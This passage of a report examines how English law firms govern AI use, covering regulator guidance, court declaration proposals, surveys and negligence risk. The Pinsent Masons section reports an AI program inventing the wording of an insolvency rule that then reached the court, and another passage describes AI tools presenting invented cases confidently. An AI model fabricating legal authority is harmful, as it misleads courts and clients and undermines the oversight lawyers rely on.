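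A court may also hold the firm responsible when the solicitor named on a document did not prepare it. In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University*, the judge found that administrative staff had put the false material before the court. He made a wasted costs order against the firm, Gordon & Thompson, and did not separately refer the solicitor to the SRA, as Legal Futures reported in *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases*. The Upper Tribunal has said, however, that a supervisor who fails to catch a junior colleague's false citations is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work.

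In its lifecycle list for small firms, the Law Society recommends training staff in how to use a tool and in its ethical use, and treats the two as equally important. It also recommends a consistent process for checking outputs and a way for staff to report problems.

The October 2026 practice note adds a warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. According to Rose, the Law Society suggests treating AI output with the same scepticism as the work of a trainee or junior colleague, and matching human involvement to the risk. This is a good starting point, but AI and trainees make different mistakes. A trainee who cannot find a case will usually say so, and a supervisor can ask how the trainee reached a conclusion. An AI tool may instead supply an invented case in the same confident prose as a real one, so a supervisor who checks only the passages that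 look weak will miss it.

The Law Society also says that human oversight becomes "increasingly important" as systems become more autonomous, and mentions AI agents in particular. An agent may search for material, choose what to use and draft a document before anyone sees the result. If it can also send emails or file documents, a check at the end comes too late. A sensible firm would require a solicitor's approval before the agent sends anything outside the firm, and would keep a record of the agent's steps.

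The SRA proposes to include AI in its statement of solicitor competence, which sets out what solicitors must be able to do. The Solicitors Qualifying Exam tests candidates against the statement, and qualified solicitors must make sure they still meet it. According to Legal Futures' *Ethics, AI, wellbeing and supervision to the fore in competence review* (2026), the consultation on the changes opened on 8 October. Solicitors would have to take account of developments in technology, including AI, when keeping up their competence, and check AI output against primary resources when doing legal research. A new section on supervision would cover overseeing the use of technology.

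### What people must declare to the court

The Law Society wanted clearer rules as well as better checking. New Law Journal's *Guarding courts from the hazards of AI* reports that in spring 2026 the Society asked ministers for a public consultation on AI across the justice system. The Society also asked the SRA to review its code of conduct and called for new rules on transparency.

In its final report of October 2026, the Civil Justice Council recommended such rules for evidence but not for lawyers' arguments. Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use* describes 15 recommendations, including a new practice direction, which is a supplement to the court rules. The main proposals on declarations are:

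| Document | Declaration |
|---|---|
| Statements of case, skeleton arguments and other advocacy documents | Lawyers would not have to declare their use of AI. |
| Statement by a witness of fact | The witness would declare that AI did not generate or influence its substantive content. |
| Expert report | The expert would declare any use of AI that generated or influenced its substantive content, with enough detail for others to test the evidence. |

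The council treats lawyers differently because they are already responsible for the accuracy of what they file, however they prepared it. A declaration that a lawyer had used AI would not show whether the cases cited were real. Evidence is different because a witness should give it "in their own words", according to the working group, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). A lawyer who gives a statement as a witness of fact would also have to make the declaration.

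The council also decided against making lawyers identify the AI tools they use. Parties would not need the court's permission to use AI in preparing their submissions either, as Carolino (2026) notes in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*. But a lawyer may still have to explain what happened if something goes wrong. In *Rodney*, for example, Grimshaw ordered both solicitors to file witness statements.

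These are recommendations, and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which makes the rules for the civil courts, still has to draft the practice direction. Some judges may act before it does. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported an instruction in line with the council's proposal in early November.

"Influenced" will probably be the hardest word to apply. The working group said it was concerned with the result of using AI rather than the use itself. The Civil Justice Council had said in its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), that transcription and spell checking needed no declaration. But a witness might refresh their memory from an AI summary of old emails and then write the statement unaided. The summary may have affected what they remembered, even though the words are their own. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Lawyers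 Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* worry that even routine preparation and research could count. Until the rule committee settles the point, solicitors would be wise to ask witnesses how they prepared and to give them the original documents instead of summaries.

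## How far firms follow the guidance

No published study appears to isolate the effect of the Law Society's guide on law firms. A firm may have written an AI policy because of the guide, the SRA, a court judgment or a client's demand, so counting policies cannot show how much the guide influenced firms. The available evidence covers who recommends the guide, how many firms have an AI policy, and whether their lawyers follow that policy.

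### Who refers to the guide

The SRA's warning notice lists the guide as further reading. *Using AI in your work*, published by the CLSB, also refers costs lawyers to the guide for an explanation of how AI works, but the CLSB's reading list still gives the August 2024 version, which predates the *Ayinde* judgment.

The CLSB is also stricter than the Law Society about telling clients. It says that costs lawyers who use AI should mention it in their client care letter, terms of engagement or privacy notice. The Law Society's practice note says that specific disclosure may be unnecessary when AI is used for internal administration. A costs lawyer employed by a firm of solicitors would be safer following the CLSB.

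These references show that regulators respect the Law Society's guidance, but not that solicitors read it. In *Rodney*, both solicitors read it only after the errors in their documents had come to light. Insurers may do more to get firms to follow the guidance. The law firm DAC Beachcroft expects underwriters to give high priority to the governance and auditing of AI, and a firm that has to describe its AI controls when it renews its policy has a good reason to introduce them.

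### How many firms use AI, and how many have a policy

Most recent surveys come from companies that sell technology or information to law firms. Clio, which sells practice management software, paid for the surveys in Legal Futures' *Small law firms embracing AI as they move away from hourly billing* and its own *Inside the UK & Ireland Legal Insights Report 2026*. LexisNexis ran the survey covered in Today's Conveyancer's *AI now 'firmly mainstream' and used by 94% of lawyers*. The regulator, the SRA, gives its own figures in its newsletter, *In the news*.

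| Source | Who or what it counted | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRA, 2024 and 2025 | Law firms | The firm uses generative AI | 14%, then 26% |
| Clio, UK | 500 solicitors, 82% at firms with 20 lawyers or fewer | The firm has adopted AI in some way | 96% |
| Clio, UK and Ireland, 2026 | More than 500 legal professionals | The person uses AI in some capacity | Nearly 90% |
| LexisNexis, September 2026 | 543 legal professionals | The person uses AI for legal work | 94% (34% daily) |

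The SRA's 26% and Clio's 96% are far apart partly because they measure different things. Adopting AI "in some way" could mean switching on a feature in the case management system, and one solicitor using AI is enough to make a firm a user. People interested in technology may also be more willing to answer a technology company's survey. Use has also grown quickly. Clio reports that 70% of legal professionals took up AI within the past year.

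Figures on written policies are much scarcer. The claim that a third of firms have no policy comes from AspiraCloud, an IT supplier, whose chief executive set it out in Legal Futures' *The AI governance gap in law firms and why it matters now* (2026). AspiraCloud actually found that 33% of firms use AI without a formal policy, while another 44% are exploring AI but have not adopted it. If these groups do not overlap, at most 23% of firms use AI with a policy, and at least 59% of the firms that use AI have none (33 ÷ 56), which is considerably more than a third. However, no more than 56% of AspiraCloud's firms would then be using AI, which is hard to reconcile with Clio's 96%. The reliability of AspiraCloud's figure depends on how many firms it asked and how it chose them.

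According to Local Government Lawyer's *Survey finds widespread adoption of AI by legal professionals* (2026), LexisNexis found that 29% of organisations have embedded AI in their strategy and operations, up from 17% in January. This is an indirect measure of whether firms follow the guidance, since a firm can have an AI policy without embedding AI in this way. It suggests that most of the lawyers using AI work in organisations that have not yet built it into their strategy and operations.

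The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) cites an American survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals that covered enforcement as well as written policies. In it, 43% said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plans for one, and only 9% said their firm had a written policy that it enforced. British firms may well do better, but a survey that counts written policies without asking about enforcement cannot show whether they do.

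None of these headline figures compares policies at small and large firms, although the Law Society wrote the guide mainly for small ones. Clio's UK sample shows that small firms have taken up AI, but they may not have the time to manage it. In Legal Support Network's *Small law firms need simple AI rules and a clear workflow*, LexisNexis advises them to adopt a few clear rules and one defined workflow. This is much less than the guide's fourteen-point checklist, and probably closer to what a sole practitioner will do.

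A firm does not breach the SRA's rules just by having no AI policy. But paragraph 7.2 of the Code requires solicitors to be able to justify their decisions, and a firm that never decided which tools its staff may use will find this difficult.

### Whether lawyers keep to the policy

The software supplier Access Legal commissioned a survey of 200 UK legal professionals in April 2026, half of them firm leaders and half practitioners. Legal Support Network's *New data from Access Legal* (2026) reports that 59% of fee earners admitted using unapproved AI tools, such as the free version of ChatGPT, for client work. If that means 59% of the 100 practitioners, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, even if the sample was random. Access Legal sells an alternative to such tools, and its announcement presents the Upper Tribunal's passing remark about privilege as settled law.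 Still, people rarely admit to breaking their employer's rules if they haven't done so.

Firms also seem to fall short on telling clients that they use AI. The Law Society Gazette's *AI is mainstream in law* (April 2026) reported, apparently from Clio's 2026 survey, that clients are usually unaware that their lawyers use it, although the Law Society already recommended clear communication.

### Pinsent Masons and the invented rule

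The most detailed evidence about a large firm comes from *Cork v Smith*, which the SRA cites in its warning notice. Mullen reconstructed how Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, sent the court two misleading letters. In March 2026, the firm applied to transfer the cases of an insolvency practitioner who was moving firms to replacements. The draft order would also have released the practitioner from liability as a liquidator. Mullen knew of no express power to do that and asked what the power was based on.

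A junior solicitor, whom the judgment calls Lawyer A, asked the question of an AI program that the firm was piloting. The program produced a hallucinated version of insolvency rule 12.37(5) that gave the court this power. The real rule deals with who may apply. Several of the program's replies included a warning to check the wording on legislation.gov.uk, the free official website, but Lawyer A does not appear to have done so.

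Steven Cottee, the supervising partner, assumed the quotation was accurate and approved the letter. Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, then gave it only a cursory review because Cottee had already checked it. Neither knew that Lawyer A had used AI. Lawyer A kept questioning the program and received another recommendation to verify the text, or at least to present it as a paraphrase. Nine minutes later Lawyer A sent the letter. The quotation marks had gone, but the invented words were still in italics after the phrase "provides as follows".

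Mullen looked up the rule, could not find the quoted words anywhere in the insolvency rules and asked for an explanation. Lawyer A then pasted the real rule into the program, which correctly replied that the wording was not there and recommended withdrawing the claim. But Poulton assumed that Lawyer A had summarised several provisions and asked for a letter explaining this. Lawyer A copied Poulton's message into the program, and the resulting letter told the court that the text had never been intended as a direct quotation. Poulton approved it without showing it to Cottee.

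Pinsent Masons referred itself to the SRA and agreed to pay its former clients' extra costs. Mullen accepted that Poulton and Cottee had not meant to mislead the court. He found Lawyer A's conduct "very troubling", but thought contempt proceedings would be disproportionate and left the investigation to the SRA. He made no final findings of fact because nobody had cross-examined the witnesses and Lawyer A had not given a statement. He wrote that he might have taken the matter no further once the firm had covered its clients' costs, if the second letter had contained the true reason and an apology.

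The firm had many of the controls that the Law Society recommends. Its AI policy warned of fabricated output, made users responsible for checking it and required a qualified person to check client work "in the usual way". Yet Poulton said she had not known about hallucinations. The usual check also depends on trust, because a partner who sees a statute quoted assumes that a qualified solicitor copied the words from it. Mullen's remedy, a small change that any firm could make, was for supervisors to make clear that juniors must say whether they used AI and whether they checked the result.

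Record-keeping was one control that did work. The program kept records, so the firm could give the court 59 pages of transcripts showing what had happened, but these helped only after the harm had occurred. Running its own AI program did not improve accuracy either, because a tool that keeps client data secure can still produce made-up law.

Mason (2026), in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI*, writes that most earlier cases involved individuals using AI without much oversight, and that the Pinsent Masons case alarmed the leaders of many law firms. One case cannot show how often large firms' controls fail, and the available totals can't either. Gateley's *The SRA's AI warning notice* (2026) cites 42 reports to the SRA of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026. The barrister Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100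 cases by late October, but that total covers the whole UK and includes suspected cases. Both numbers also leave out errors that nobody noticed. The Pinsent Masons error could have been missed too, because the application was uncontested, so no opponent was there to check the rule, and a busier judge might not have caught it.

### Are firms using agentic AI?

In April 2026, a Law Society report found no evidence of agentic AI in legal practice. *AI in legal practice* (Tombs, 2026) describes the report as a foresight exercise built on interviews, scenarios and comparisons between countries. Interviews can reveal what well-placed people have seen, but they are a poor way to establish that nobody in the profession uses agentic AI.

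The finding depends even more on how agentic AI is defined. The Law Society's *The future of agentic AI in legal practice* describes agentic systems as setting goals, planning and acting without needing human instruction. It classes tools that work under a lawyer's supervision as generative AI in a structured workflow. Since the SRA requires a lawyer to supervise the work, a firm that follows the rules could hardly use anything that meets the definition. The finding is therefore close to true by definition, and is weak evidence of how much work firms delegate to AI. Tombs expects firms to hand over such functions gradually, with no clear moment at which their systems become agentic.

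Results differ in surveys that let respondents decide what counts as agentic. The information company Thomson Reuters surveyed more than 1,500 organisations, including law firms, tax firms and governments, and 15% said they already used agentic AI (Furman, 2026, *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI*). Half of firms were planning or considering it (Warren, 2026, *Agentic AI following GenAI's growth trajectory in legal*). The survey was not specific to England and Wales, and some respondents probably meant what the Law Society calls AI agents.

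Suppliers and regulators are already acting on AI agents, even though the definition is not settled, so the April finding is not a good reason for solicitors to put off writing rules for agents. Legal IT Insider's *Legal AI is dead. Long live Legal AI?* describes a product from the legal AI company Legora that lets lawyers build a tracker of regulatory changes in about a minute. In May the Bar Standards Board told barristers to treat agentic systems with "absolute caution" (Taddia, 2026, *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns*). The SRA has authorised a firm, Garfield.Law, to provide legal services purely through AI, helping businesses recover unpaid debts. The SRA first sought reassurance about quality checks, and the system cannot propose case law.

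### Could a solicitor be negligent for not using AI?

Firms that adopt AI slowly could also face negligence claims. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, raised this risk in July 2026. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, the taskforce expects a claim over a failure to use AI to depend partly on expert evidence about what competent professionals do.

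The taskforce gives the modest example of a solicitor in the Business and Property Courts who fails to advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool for reviewing large volumes of documents. Sharp had already noted in *Ayinde* that AI helps to manage large disclosure exercises in those courts, so the example concerns an existing use of AI. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, cites the more demanding example of a radiologist who fails to use a highly effective and reasonably priced system for detecting tumours. Few legal AI tools have comparable evidence that they work.

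The taskforce's statements do not bind the courts, as Pinsent Masons' *Use of AI in litigation could itself become contentious, says expert* pointed out when the draft appeared. But English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

Rose reports that the Law Society replied in its practice note that it was "not aware of any existing or planned positive duties" to use AI. Both positions can be correct, because no professional rule tells solicitors to use AI, but a client can still sue over a particular failure that fell below the standard of a competent solicitor and caused a loss. Since the Law Society and the SRA have no guidance on when to use AI, a court would have to rely heavily on expert evidence. The claimant's lawyers might cite the surveys, but the fact that 94% of lawyers use AI for something does not show that a competent solicitor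 would have used it for the task in dispute.

The taskforce was firmer about careless use, saying that professionals who fail to oversee an AI system's output are likely to be negligent, and that a solicitor who puts confidential information into an unsuitable system is highly likely to be in breach of duty. A firm that rushes to adopt AI for fear of being sued could therefore increase its risk. It would do better to consider the tools available for its main types of work and write down its reasons for rejecting any of them.
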